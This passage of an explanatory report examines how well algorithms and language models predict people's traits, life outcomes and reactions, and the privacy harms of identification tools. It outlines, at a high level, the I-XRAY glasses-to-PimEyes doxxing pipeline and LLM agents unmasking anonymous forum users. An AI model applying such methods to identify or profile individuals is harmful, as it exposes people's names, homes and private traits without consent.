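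The conclusion could still be wrong, since teachers come home from school too. Health inferences can go wrong in the same way. Someone who writes about checking blood sugar before lunch probably has diabetes, but could be a parent describing a child's routine. To limit such errors, *GraphProfiler* (2026) instructs the model to avoid stereotypes, explain which clues it used and answer "Unknown" if the text doesn't support a conclusion. A human reviewer can use the explanation to check whether a clue refers to the writer.

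A language model can also guess people's traits from the adverts they are shown, without anything they wrote. In *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025), Google's Gemini chose the right age bracket for 41% of people, compared with 21% for always guessing the most common bracket. On average, its guess was less than one bracket away. For employment, calling everyone a full-time worker would have been right 57% of the time, so a supplier who quotes 60% accuracy for that trait has given little evidence that its system can predict it. Income was hard for both the model and human judges to guess.

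As with predictions from faces, a tool that describes an audience fairly well can still be wrong about an individual. Its predictions do more harm if someone also uses them to identify the person behind an anonymous account.

### How children's lives turn out

Predicting what will happen to someone in several years is harder than guessing their present age. In 2017 the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues organised a public test of such predictions, the Fragile Families Challenge, using a study that had followed more than 4,200 US families since a child's birth. The study's interviews and tests covered health, school, money and family life. Entrants received thousands of facts about each family from birth until the child was nine, and had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and whether the household was short of necessities.

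*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that researchers submitted 160 models, from standard statistics to machine learning, and that all performed poorly. The best did only modestly better than a simple model with four variables picked by an expert.

Six outcomes might just have been an unlucky choice, so Cantrell and colleagues, with Salganik among them, tried 484 from the same study. They measured accuracy as:

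R² = 1 − (model's total squared error) / (total squared error from guessing the average)

Perfect predictions score 1, and guessing the average for everyone scores 0. The median score across outcomes was 0.03, which means the model's typical error was about 1.5% smaller than the error from guessing the average. For 31% of outcomes, the model did no better than guessing the average.

The most predictable outcomes tended to change slowly. Predictions of whether the child's parents were married to each other scored 0.63, those of the teenager's height 0.62 and those of household income 0.53. Complex models added little even for these outcomes. For height, a model given only the child's sex and their height relative to other children at age nine did as well as the best of thousands of models. Across all outcomes, the winning model typically improved R² by only 0.01 over a model with a single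 variable.

These results come from 2,121 families and predictions six years ahead. A welfare agency may have records on far more people and need to look only a few months ahead, which should make prediction easier. But it must apply patterns from past years to new cases, whereas the researchers trained and tested their models on children of the same generation. An agency that buys such a model should compare its accuracy with that of a one-variable rule on the agency's own cases.

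### Deaths in Denmark

Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2024), in *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, had much more data, from Danish national registers that record people's jobs, pay, addresses and hospital visits day by day. The researchers turned each entry into a short "sentence" of codes, such as those for banking, the town of Køge, an income level and the job of manager. They trained a model called life2vec on these sequences by hiding some codes and having it fill them in, much as developers train a language model. They then trained it to predict which people aged 35 to 65 would die in the four years from January 2016.

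News outlets reported that life2vec was about 78% accurate. This figure is the *balanced* accuracy, the average of the share of deaths the model predicted and the share of survivors it classified correctly. Predicting that everyone will survive therefore scores 50%, however few people die. The supplement to *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (2023) compares life2vec with simpler models and also gives the F1 score, which is high only if a model predicts most of the deaths and most of its predictions of death are correct.

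| Model | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Age and sex only | 55.5% | 0.161 |
| Logistic regression on counts of events | 63.9% | 0.201 |
| Simple neural network on counts of events | 76.8% | 0.345 |
| Recurrent neural network on sequences | 77.8% | 0.395 |
| life2vec | 78.8% | 0.443 |

Predictions from age and sex alone are far worse, so the records must contain further information about who is at risk. A version of life2vec without any health records still reached 76.4%, so an organisation that holds only people's work histories could learn something about their risk of dying.

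The published scores imply that about 7,600 of the 100,000 people in each test sample died, and that the model flagged about 5,300 of them along with roughly 10,900 people who survived. About one flag in three was therefore correct. The model's overall accuracy was about 87%, lower than the 92% it would have achieved by predicting that everyone would survive. In a group where only 2% of people died within four years, about 11% of flags would be correct at the same error rates.

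That could be enough for a doctor to offer a check-up, but it doesn't justify refusing someone a mortgage. Savcisens and colleagues describe life2vec as a research prototype, and the rules on access to the Danish data forbid using the model for automated decisions about individuals. Some deaths were probably impossible for any such model to predict. The researchers found two accident victims among the people who died after life2vec had rated them as very safe.

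### Births in the Netherlands

*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch contest that compared large official records with a small survey. Using only information from 2020 or earlier, 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023.

| | Official registers | Survey |
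|---|---|---|
| People with known outcomes for training | About 4 million | 987 |
| Share who had a child | 15% | 22% |
| Share of new parents the best model found | 64% | 66% |
| Share of its flags that were correct | 55% | 91% |
| F1 | 0.59 | 0.76 |

Part of the survey model's lead comes from the higher share of new parents in the survey. When the organisers removed this difference, the model's F1 score fell to 0.63. With only 395 people in the survey test, that was too close to the registers' score to show which model was better. But when the organisers ran both models on the same people, the survey model made smaller errors.

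The survey's main advantage was that it asked people whether and when they intended to have a child. A model using only those answers had an F1 of 0.64, and most of the contestants' survey models failed to beat it. Tax, job and address records for four million people did not make up for the lack of these answers. But the advantage depends on honest answers, and people may be less open with an employer than with a researcher.

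The newest methods did not help much either. A version of life2vec and a language model given people's records as text each scored 0.57 on the register data, slightly below an established method based on decision trees.

### Forecasting crime

Crime prediction combines a rare event with unreliable records. Some systems predict where a crime will happen, and others who will commit one.

The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) checked 23,631 predictions that the company Geolitica, formerly PredPol, had made for police in Plainfield, New Jersey. Each prediction named a type of crime and a location. Fewer than 100, or under 0.5%, matched a crime that was later reported. The success rate was 0.6% for robberies and serious assaults and 0.1% for burglaries.

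The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) counted only places that no patrol had visited, because a patrol may itself prevent the predicted crime. Only Plainfield supplied patrol records covering enough time to tell visited places from unvisited ones.

Software with a low success rate may still do better than chance. If randomly chosen places had a matching crime once in 2,000 predictions, one in 250 would be an eightfold improvement. Correct predictions of crimes that went unreported also count as failures here. But with so few matches, a police force would need good evidence that these patrols did more good than officers could do elsewhere. A supplier should be able to show how its predictions compare with patrolling the streets that had the most crime last year.

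The UK's Ministry of Justice has studied how to predict which individuals will kill. The campaign group Statewatch obtained documents about the ministry's Homicide Prediction Project, which became public in April 2025. Statewatch's *UK Ministry of Justice secretly developing murder prediction system* reports that Greater Manchester Police shared data on between 100,000 and 500,000 people, including victims, witnesses and missing people as well as suspects. The ministry expected information on mental health, addiction and self-harm to have "significant predictive power".

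The ministry told Statewatch that the project was a study of which offenders' characteristics increase the risk of homicide, according to Euronews' *Can governments stop killings before they happen?* (2025). It has since renamed the project "sharing data to improve risk assessment". Statewatch points out that the documents also mention putting the system into operation. The documents do not appear to include any accuracy results.

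Even an accurate model would have trouble with such a rare crime. Suppose that 50 of 500,000 people will kill someone, and that a model finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 40 future killers and about 5,000 other people, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. Police might reasonably use a weak signal to offer someone help with addiction. They could not justify treating all 5,040 people as dangerous. (EU law forbids some predictions of this kind.)

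The ministry already uses another tool, the Offender Assessment System, to estimate the risk that convicted people will reoffend. Its predictions can influence sentencing and release decisions. According to Statewatch, the ministry's research found the tool less accurate for Black, Asian and mixed-race offenders than for white offenders.

### Feedback in police data

An arrest record depends on what the police did as well as on what the person did. If two people carry the same drug and officers search only one, only that person gets a record. A model trained on arrests then rates the person who was searched as the greater risk. Testing the model on later arrests won't expose the mistake, because those arrests depend on the same search habits. Reports from victims are less affected, since a burgled household usually calls the police whether or not a patrol was nearby.

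Predictions can make the distortion worse. Suppose two districts have the same amount of drug dealing, but the police have recorded 55 offences in one and 45 in the other. The force has ten patrols, each of which finds five offences a month wherever it goes. If the software sends every patrol to the district with more recorded offences, the totals are 105 and 45 after one month, and 355 and 45 after six. The first district now looks like a serious hotspot, although both still have the same amount of drug dealing.

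Dividing the patrols in proportion to past records avoids this runaway effect but does not correct the original error. The first district would get 55% of the patrols and go on producing 55% of the recorded offences. To discover that the districts have the same amount of crime, the force needs information that doesn't depend on its predictions, such as records from patrols sent to randomly chosen places or a survey of residents about crime. A buyer should ask which records a product learns from and whether its predictions affect those records.

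### Whether more data will remove the limit

Savcisens and colleagues concluded from the Danish registers that "accurate individual predictions are indeed possible" with sufficiently detailed data, and their results improved as they added more kinds of record. *LifeSentence* (2026) describes a language model that predicts the next event in someone's life, such as a job change or the end of their education. It got both the event and the person's age right 35.3% of the time, three times as often as the closest deep-learning model. All the models did worse for people in their twenties, when many events happen close together.

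*Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* (2024) gives three explanations for the poor results in the Fragile Families Challenge. Researchers may not understand child development well enough, the study may have had too few families, or the outcomes may be inherently unpredictable.

For births, the Dutch contest provides evidence against the second explanation. Training on more than about 100,000 people barely improved the best register model. Better algorithms may not be enough either, because quite different methods tended to fail on the same people. The top five register models all missed the same 21% of new parents.

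Sivak and colleagues also estimated how much of the error comes from chance. They simulated a population in which a model was given each person's age, whether they had a partner and whether they wanted a child, while conception, miscarriage and failed contraception remained random. The best possible F1 for the survey was between 0.86 and 0.94, below the maximum of 1, depending on how many births result from failed contraception. The best real model scored 0.76, so better information could still improve predictions.

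The true limit could be higher than this estimate, because genetic or medical data might explain some of what the simulation treats as luck. It could also be lower, because the simulation leaves out break-ups, lost jobs and changes of mind.

Such events may also explain much of the difficulty in predicting other outcomes. For *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), researchers interviewed 73 people in 40 of the Fragile Families households to find out why predictions fail. A survey at age nine cannot record an accident at 12 or a teacher who takes an interest in the child at 14. Data collected more often would capture such events after they happened, which would improve predictions about the next few months more than predictions about years ahead.

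An organisation may gain more by spending its money on something other than prediction. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites studies in which a single variable, or information about a neighbourhood or district, was competitive with complex models. It also cites theoretical work finding that when help is very scarce, providing more of it usually does more good than choosing recipients more precisely. A school that can tutor only 20 of its 200 struggling pupils may do better to hire another tutor than to buy a more accurate model.

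## Predicting how people will react

A company's records may not be much help in predicting how customers will react to a price rise if it has never tried anything similar. Language models can answer questions about a price, policy or advert that no real person has seen, so market researchers, pollsters and social scientists have started to use them to simulate respondents. A simulated respondent can represent a type of person, such as a retired teacher in Ohio, or one particular person, in which case it is called a digital twin.

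The usual method has four steps:

1. Researchers gather interviews, survey answers or past choices from real people.
2. They include this material in the model's instructions, or train the model on it.
3. They show the model something new and ask it to answer as those people would.
4. They put the same question to the real people and compare the answers.

A supplier can skip the fourth step and still sell the forecasts, because a simulated answer sounds plausible whether or not it is right.

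### An 85% score from two-hour interviews

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes digital twins of 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewer spoke to each person for about two hours about their life and views. The researchers gave each transcript to a language model, which answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a US survey of attitudes and behaviour. The participants answered the same questions themselves, and again two weeks later.

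The twins gave the same answer as the real person 68.85% of the time. People matched their own earlier answers 81.25% of the time. The headline score is the ratio of the two:

0.6885 / 0.8125 = 0.85

Dividing by people's own consistency is reasonable, because a model can hardly predict answers that people themselves change within two weeks. But the resulting score is higher than the share of answers the twins got right. They got nearly one question in three wrong, while readers of a headline like eWeek's *AI Simulation Replicates Human Behavior With 85% Accuracy Across 1,000 Individuals* (2024) might assume they got 85% right.

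Random guessing would have matched 27% of the answers. Simulations that had only the person's age, gender, race and political views scored 0.71, or about 58% before the division, so the interview added about 11 percentage points.

In a 2026 update using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Park and colleagues combined the interviews with survey answers. They also had the model answer with no information about the person, to see whether the twins' answers resembled those of real individuals or just these generic ones. The table shows the results for 200 participants.

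| Information given to the model | Agreement with the real person | Agreement with the generic respondent |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic details | 61% | 75% |
| Interview and survey answers | 73% | 64% |

The people gave the same answers 80% of the time when asked again, and the richer twins came fairly close to that rate. Some of the twins' success came from looking up answers, because the interviews stated the answer to about one question in ten. The interviews also gave the model a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For instance, a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

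The survey mostly covers opinions and circumstances that people already have. The researchers also tested reactions to a new situation, using economic games played for real money. In one, a player decides how much of a sum to share with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the updated twins' choices were off by 0.27 to 0.29 on average, depending on the information they had. Guessing the average choice for every player would have been off by 0.28. In Scientific American's *I Gave My Personality to an AI Agent. Here's What Happened Next*, Michael Bernstein, one of the researchers, said that two hours seem enough "to gather a sense of your attitudes". The game results suggest that they aren't enough to predict what someone will do with money.

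### Ranking messages before anyone sees them

Many users don't need to predict individuals. A health department choosing between two vaccination leaflets only needs to know which one works better on average.

*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 70 US survey experiments that compared how people responded to different messages or other stimuli. The researchers had GPT-4 simulate the participants, then calculated how much each one changed the average simulated answer. Across 476 effects, the correlation between predicted and real changes was 0.85, at least as high as human forecasters achieved.

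Some of the results might have been in GPT-4's training data. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, the version published in *Nature* in 2026, reports that the correlation stayed high for studies that had not been published or posted before the training data ended. In a second collection of 15 very large studies with 606 effects, correlations were lower but similar to those of pooled expert forecasts.

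The model was much worse at predicting the size of the effects, which were about twice as large in the simulations as in reality, according to a commentary by the economist Steve Bickley. If the model predicts that one leaflet will raise the share of people willing to be vaccinated by 8 percentage points and another by 4, the first is probably better, but the real gains may be closer to 4 and 2. If the campaign needs a gain of 5 points to justify its cost, the department would waste its money by relying on the forecast. Bickley adds that combining the model's predictions with human forecasts worked better than using either alone.

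Another 2026 study tested whether GPT-4 could predict answers to questionnaires that nobody had yet answered. Researchers at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem had it write one personality questionnaire based on a psychiatric manual and another based on astrology books. According to 台灣產經新聞網's *研究發現 ChatGPT 能在受試者參加前 預測人格測試結果* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, the model's predictions of the average answers and the relationships between answers came close to the results from 600 adults. The researchers warned that the method may not work as well in other languages or outside Western cultures.

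### Centaur and choices in the laboratory

Psychology experiments often record choices rather than opinions, such as which of two gambles someone takes. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) wrote out such experiments as text and trained a language model to predict each choice from the text before it, including the person's earlier choices. They started with Meta's Llama 3.1 and trained it on over 10 million decisions by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments, according to heise online's *Study*. Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of training better than psychologists' existing models did.

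The paper's 2025 *Nature* version, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, presents Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. Critics object that prediction alone can't support this claim. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur contains no proposed mechanism of thought and could probably model any data with regular patterns, human or not. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that two systems can produce the same answers by completely different processes. The researchers found that Centaur predicted human players in economic games far better than artificial ones (64% against 35%). But they had trained it on human choices, so this result doesn't show that it reaches those choices the way people do.

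When no one knows how a model works, only a new test can show whether its predictions will hold for a question that differs from the experiments. This matters even to a buyer who cares only about how well the model predicts.

### A correct average with wrong individuals

Suppose a company asks six customers to rate a new price from 1 (terrible) to 7 (excellent), after a model has forecast their answers.

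| Customer | Forecast | Real answer | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Omar | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Lucy | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Dev | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Ella | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Tom | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Average | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The average forecast is exactly right because the errors cancel out. That is enough if the company only wants to know how customers as a whole will rate the price. But if it wants to offer a discount to the people most likely to leave, the forecast is nearly useless. It gives Ruth and Omar the same score, although Ruth dislikes the price and Omar likes it. The correlation between the forecasts and the real answers is only 0.27.

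Real digital twins have done even worse on this measure. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins by giving GPT-4.1 each participant's answers to over 500 questions. They then ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of these participants and compared their responses with their twins' on 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a news article or apply for a job. The average correlation between participants' and twins' responses was 0.20. If answers are roughly normally distributed, a twin-based forecast would correctly pick which of two random people gave the higher answer about 56% of the time.

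Peng and colleagues also calculated an accuracy score for each outcome:

accuracy = 1 − (average error / range of the scale)

A score of 0.75 means little without a comparison, as the table shows. The last column converts each score into points on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Basis of the answers | Correlation | Accuracy | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.001 | 0.629 | 2.2 points |
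| GPT-4.1, no personal information | 0.080 | 0.734 | 1.6 points |
| GPT-4.1, 14 demographic facts | 0.145 | 0.746 | 1.5 points |
| GPT-4.1, over 500 answers | 0.197 | 0.748 | 1.5 points |

Hundreds of answers about a person reduced the average error by less than a tenth of a point compared with knowing nothing about them. The answers helped more with ranking people, as measured by correlation. Other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not solve the problem, and the best correlation from any set-up was 0.23. Centaur did worse than GPT as a basis for the twins, possibly because it builds on an older model.

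The results of Park and colleagues look better partly because they calculated correlations differently. They compared each person's answers with the twin's across several questions or traits. A model can do well on this test just by giving high answers to the questions that usually get them. In their 2026 update, simulations based only on demographic details reached a correlation of 0.73 for personality traits, yet their average error was no smaller than that from giving everyone the average score. A company that wants to predict *which* customers will leave needs the correlation across people for a single question.

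*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found the same problem when models predicted people's answers to personality questionnaires from their writing. Many models had a low average error because their predictions stayed close to the typical answers. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, but only for some traits.

Averages can also be wrong if most of the errors are in the same direction. In the study by Peng and colleagues, the twins' average answer differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations. They calculate that the twins' average is about as informative as asking ten real people. A model can still predict the difference between two messages, because if it makes everyone a point too agreeable for both, the error cancels out. This may be why GPT-4 ranked messages well in the survey experiments.

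### Too little variety, stereotypes and remembered results

Simulated people are usually too similar to one another. On 154 of the 164 outcomes, the twins' answers varied less than real people's. This can hide the people a company most needs to know about. Suppose 1,000 customers' opinions follow a normal distribution, and the 23 who are at least two standard deviations below the average are angry enough to complain publicly. In the 2026 update by Park and colleagues, simulations based on demographic details had only 70% of the real spread. A simulation with that spread would show about 2 angry customers instead of 23. With interviews and surveys, the spread rose to 87%, which would give about 11.

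Twins' answers are also stereotyped. In the study by Peng and colleagues, twins based on people's full set of answers resembled twins based on demographic facts alone more than they resembled the real people. The twins were also less accurate for people with less education or lower incomes, so a council that consulted simulated residents could misjudge the people who depend most on its services. Richer information may reduce the disparity. In the 2026 update, the largest gap in accuracy between education groups fell from 6.9 percentage points with demographic details to 2.7 with interviews and surveys.

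Some of the twins' errors have a consistent direction. The twins found hiring algorithms more acceptable and targeted advertising less intrusive than the real people did, so an employer who used them to test opinion about hiring software would overestimate how acceptable people find it. The twins also answered factual questions almost perfectly, so a bank could learn little from them about whether real customers will understand a fee.

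A model can look better than it is if its training data contains the test questions. For example, people tend to stick with an option that someone has already selected for them, which is called the default effect. The twins showed this effect strongly in a classic experiment but not in a new one designed to test the same thing. A buyer should therefore ask for results on questions that were unpublished when the model was trained.

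Training can reduce some of these faults. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. This brought the spread of its simulated answers closer to that of real answers, even for studies not included in its training data.

*Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* recommends another approach, which is to combine a model's predictions with human answers instead of replacing those answers. Suppose a model predicts that 60% of a company's 10,000 customers will accept a price rise. The company asks a random 500 of them, and 45% accept, but the model had predicted 58% for that group. Subtracting the 13-point error from the overall forecast gives 47%. If the model's predictions correlate with the real answers, this estimate will be more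 precise than one based on the 500 answers alone.

### Checking a 90% claim

On 12 November 2026, the New York start-up millionways launched Thorsten-4, which it calls a "Large Psychology Model". Customers supply a person's interview transcripts, emails or chats, and the model assesses 50 traits and predicts how that person will act. The company reports 90% predictive accuracy, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Can AI predict human behaviour?* (2026). The company says it checked the results against established psychological assessments and people's later behaviour, and that its research involved over 7,000 participants.

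An accuracy of 90% can mean very little if one outcome is far more common than the others, or if most people give similar answers. On a question about feeling a lack of control in the study by Peng and colleagues, simulations based only on demographics had an accuracy score of 0.892, but their correlation with the real answers was 0.105, so they barely captured the differences between people.

Earlier research on language and personality found much weaker links than the company's figure might suggest. MoveTheNeedle.news cites a meta-analysis of more than 85,000 people in which the types of words they used explained about 5% of the variation in their personality scores. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22, the same as Kosinski and colleagues found when they predicted politics from faces. Thorsten-4 could do better, because counting words ignores most of what a sentence means. But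 such a large improvement needs strong evidence, and the company would have to publish at least the following:

- What the model predicted. "Will resign within six months" is something a tester can check, but "handles conflict badly" depends on who is judging. The company's launch material says that Thorsten-4 predicts intent, while its research page says that Thorsten does not infer it.
- How the 90% was calculated, how many possible answers there were, and how common each one was.
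- Results for people the model had never seen, in the setting where customers will use it. Cautious wording on a call with investors may mean something else in a job interview.
- The score of a simple rule on the same people, such as always choosing the most common outcome or using only age and occupation.
- The correlation across people for each outcome, and both kinds of error at the threshold the customer will use.
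- Results by accent, first language and disability, since someone may hesitate because they are speaking a second language.

To test the product's predictions in hiring, the company would have to follow candidates into the job and see how they handle real disagreements. In finance, the company cites a 37% return, but that figure comes from testing and excludes trading costs. A hedge fund has reportedly begun trading $50 million using the product, but the launch announcement included no returns from live trading.

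### Choosing the message most likely to work

A sender who can forecast reactions can test hundreds of messages on simulated people and send only the most promising one. This could help a charity or a health service, but it also works for propaganda. Bickley reports that the *Nature* study tested whether GPT-4 could identify the social media posts most likely to put people off COVID vaccines. Even if a model will not write such posts, someone could still use it to choose among existing ones.

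Tailoring a message to each person is harder than finding the best one for a group, because the software has to predict how the same person would respond to different messages. Nobody can observe this directly, since someone who has read one message is no longer new to the subject. Researchers instead look for interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another, as when a discount attracts new customers but annoys loyal ones. *The AI interviewer* cites a study that repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 and reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions.

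Poorly tailored messages can persuade fewer people than a single message sent to everyone. Suppose that, out of 100 voters, 60 can be persuaded only by a message about taxes and the other 40 only by one about schools. Sending everyone the tax message persuades 60 people. Software that picks the right message for 55% of the voters persuades 55. It would have to be right for more than 60% of them to do better than the tax message alone.

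Experiments on tailored persuasion have had mixed results. In one study of short debates, GPT-4 had basic demographic information about its opponents. MoveTheNeedle.news reports that it was more persuasive than human debaters in about 64% of the pairings where the two were not equally persuasive. This doesn't show how much the information contributed, because GPT-4 may also argue well without it.

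In 2017, Sandra Matz and colleagues reported that Facebook adverts matched to people's personalities produced up to 50% more purchases than mismatched ones. Critics pointed out that Facebook's own software helps decide who sees each advert, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts tested tailoring more directly in 2024 by randomly giving over 8,000 people either tailored or untailored political messages written by GPT-4. The messages were persuasive, but on average the tailored ones worked no better than the untailored ones.

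A campaign or shop can run the same test on software it is thinking of buying. It would send a random half of its audience the messages the software picks for each person, and send the other half the single message that does best overall. If the two halves respond equally well, the personal data did not improve the results.

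## Assessing the harm to privacy and civil liberties

Accuracy tests do not measure the harm a system can do when it identifies someone correctly. In August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a man facing prison for peaceful protest. Police found pictures of the journey online and arrested him at a metro station a week later. A court then fined him. The European Court of Human Rights later accepted that the police had used facial recognition in his case. The software seems to have done what the police wanted, and a more accurate version would have helped them find more people like him.

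Anyone judging a system therefore needs to ask what harm follows if it is wrong, and what harm follows if it is right.

| System | Harm if it is wrong | Harm if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Police face search | Police arrest someone who only looks like the suspect | Police can name everyone at a peaceful protest |
| Glasses that name strangers | The wearer harasses the wrong person | A stalker learns where someone lives |
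| Emotion monitor at work | A worker loses pay for anger they did not feel | A manager learns about a worker's divorce |
| Health prediction | An insurer charges a healthy person more | An insurer learns of an illness the person has told nobody about |

Greater accuracy reduces the harms in the middle column but can increase those in the last column, because the system exposes more people and its users have more reason to rely on it. A higher threshold or a careful reviewer can prevent false matches, but the harm from correct matches calls for limits on who may search, for what purpose, and how long anyone may keep the results.

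### From a stranger's face to a name

People in a crowd can usually see one another without learning who anyone is. Face search engines weaken this anonymity by connecting faces to web pages.

Clearview AI gathers photographs from public websites, computes a template for each face and stores it with the address of the page. When a police officer uploads a picture of a stranger, the software returns similar faces with links to their pages. A linked page, such as a staff directory or a news report about a charity run, may include the person's name. This can happen even if the person didn't post the picture or know about it.

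According to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI*, the company's collection holds more than 70 billion images. That is over eight for every person alive, though some people will have hundreds and others none. Even a false match rate of one in a billion would return about 70 wrong pictures per search on average, so an investigator has to check the pages where the matched pictures appeared.

Mistakes can affect people who have nothing to do with an investigation. ID Tech Wire's *Clearview AI* describes a search for a man named Sant in which some results showed a different man and his family. Internal databases at the US Department of Homeland Security then linked those pictures to Sant.

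Clearview sells mainly to police and government agencies, but anyone can use PimEyes, a similar search engine. PimEyes tells users to search only for their own faces, which can help them find intimate pictures posted without their consent, but they can just as easily upload a photograph of a neighbour.

### What camera glasses add

In 2024, the Harvard students AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio showed how little work it takes to automate such a search. Their system, I-XRAY, worked in four steps:

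1. A pair of Meta's Ray-Ban glasses streamed video to a computer.
2. A program picked out faces and searched for them on PimEyes.
3. A language model read the pages that came back and worked out the person's name.
4. The program looked up the name in public databases to find a phone number and home address.

The Harvard Crimson (2024) describes a video in which Ardayfio greets a woman at a station by name and says they met through a local foundation. She agrees and smiles, although they are strangers. The video shows that the method can work, but not how often it fails or names the wrong person. Nguyen and Ardayfio (2024), in *I-XRAY*, said they wanted to raise awareness and would not release the tool. They published advice on leaving the databases instead.

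A phone could have run the same search, but the glasses make it harder for the other person to notice because the wearer only has to look at that person. *Your Glasses Shouldn’t Be Able to Dox Me* (Collins, 2026) reports that Meta's manufacturing partner sold more than 7 million pairs in 2025. A light on the front comes on during recording, and Meta says current models disable the camera if something blocks the light. People who see the light can tell that the camera is on, but not whether software is looking up their names.

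Meta does not currently offer face identification on its glasses, but it has built a working version. In June 2026, WIRED reported that the company's glasses app contained unreleased code for a feature called NameTag, which turned a face into 2,048 numbers and alerted the wearer when it recognised someone. *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the app is on over 50 million phones. The code could also crop faces it did not recognise and store them on the phone.

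Meta removed the code a day after the report. According to TechCentral.ie's *Meta secretly added facial recognition to its smart glasses*, the company said that nothing had shipped to consumers and that it was not building a central face database. The digital rights group EFF says Meta refused to tell WIRED whether NameTag would return, and Next Reality's *Meta Smart Glasses Facial Recognition* notes that the company has not permanently ruled out the technology. *Meta Patents AI Glasses to Use Facial Recognition to Identify People* (Cox, 2026) reports that Meta also obtained a patent in August on using face recognition to compile video highlights of a wearer's evening.

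The harm such a feature would do depends mostly on whom it can recognise. MacRumors (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that Meta was considering recognising people the wearer already knows on its platforms, and also strangers with public accounts on sites such as Instagram. The first option would help someone who struggles to remember faces. According to Senator Edward Markey's office (2026), three US senators who questioned Meta's plans acknowledged that the technology may also benefit blind people. Glasses that recognise only 50 friends who have agreed to it need no database of strangers and can delete every other face immediately. The second option would let wearers identify strangers who may have opened an account years ago to share holiday pictures.

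*How Existing Laws Can Address Surveillance Fears About Smart Glasses* (Ambrose, 2026) argues that US policymakers should use existing laws against misuse and pass a general federal privacy law instead of writing rules for one technology. A law against stalking applies whatever device the stalker uses. But victims can only complain about misuse they know about, and the strangers the Harvard students approached did not know how the students had found their names.

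### Gait, voice, movement and Wi-Fi

Covering the face does not always prevent recognition. Researchers have identified people from several other signals, though mostly under helpful conditions.

Hanqing Chao and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to identify people by their gait, using silhouettes of them walking, and tested it on 50 other people. Its top match was correct 95.0% of the time when they wore ordinary clothes, 87.2% when they carried a bag and 70.4% when they wore a coat. Identifying one person among 50 is also far easier than identifying one in a city.

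Voice recognition can be very accurate when it only has to compare two recordings. Brecht Desplanques and colleagues (2020) tested a system on interviews with celebrities and found a threshold at which it wrongly matched different speakers about 0.87% of the time and missed true matches equally often. A bank can use such a system to check a caller who has already given an account number. In a search of a million voices, the same threshold would wrongly match about 8,700 people. But an employer who wants to know which of 20 workers phoned a journalist has only 19 wrong voices to rule out, and would have about an 85% chance of matching none of them.

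Virtual reality headsets record how people move their heads and hands. Vivek Nair and colleagues (2023) used recordings from 55,541 players of Beat Saber, a game where players slash at flying blocks in time to music. From 100 seconds of movement, their model identified the right player 94.33% of the time. Everyone was playing the same game, so the result may not hold for other activities, such as walking round a virtual shop. Still, the game has to collect these movements to work, so players cannot switch the recording off.

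Wi-Fi signals can identify people who carry no device, because each body disturbs radio waves slightly differently. In 2025, Julian Todt and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology analysed the unencrypted messages that ordinary Wi-Fi equipment sends about its signal, and identified 197 volunteers with almost 100% accuracy. They had recorded each volunteer beforehand in the same setting, which a café owner could not easily do with every customer.

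All four methods need an earlier sample with a name attached. Without one, a system may still recognise that the same unknown person has come back. A shop that recognises a returning visitor can add a name later, perhaps when the visitor pays by card, and link it to all the earlier visits.

### Unmasking anonymous accounts

Writing style alone can identify an author. In 2012, Arvind Narayanan and colleagues matched anonymous text samples to blogs by 100,000 authors, and the top guess was right over 20% of the time. Language models can also use what people write about. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues gave AI agents summaries of online profiles and had them search the web for the person behind each one.

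The researchers chose 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to LinkedIn, so that the agent's answers could be checked. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the profiles. The agent named 226 users correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and mostly declined to guess at the rest. So 90% of the names it gave were right, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile.

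These users had not been hiding their identities, so their posts probably revealed more than those of someone who was. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this bias. They also tried the method on transcripts of interviews with 33 scientists, from which the publisher had removed some identifying details. The agent named nine of the scientists correctly, as far as the researchers could tell, and two wrongly.

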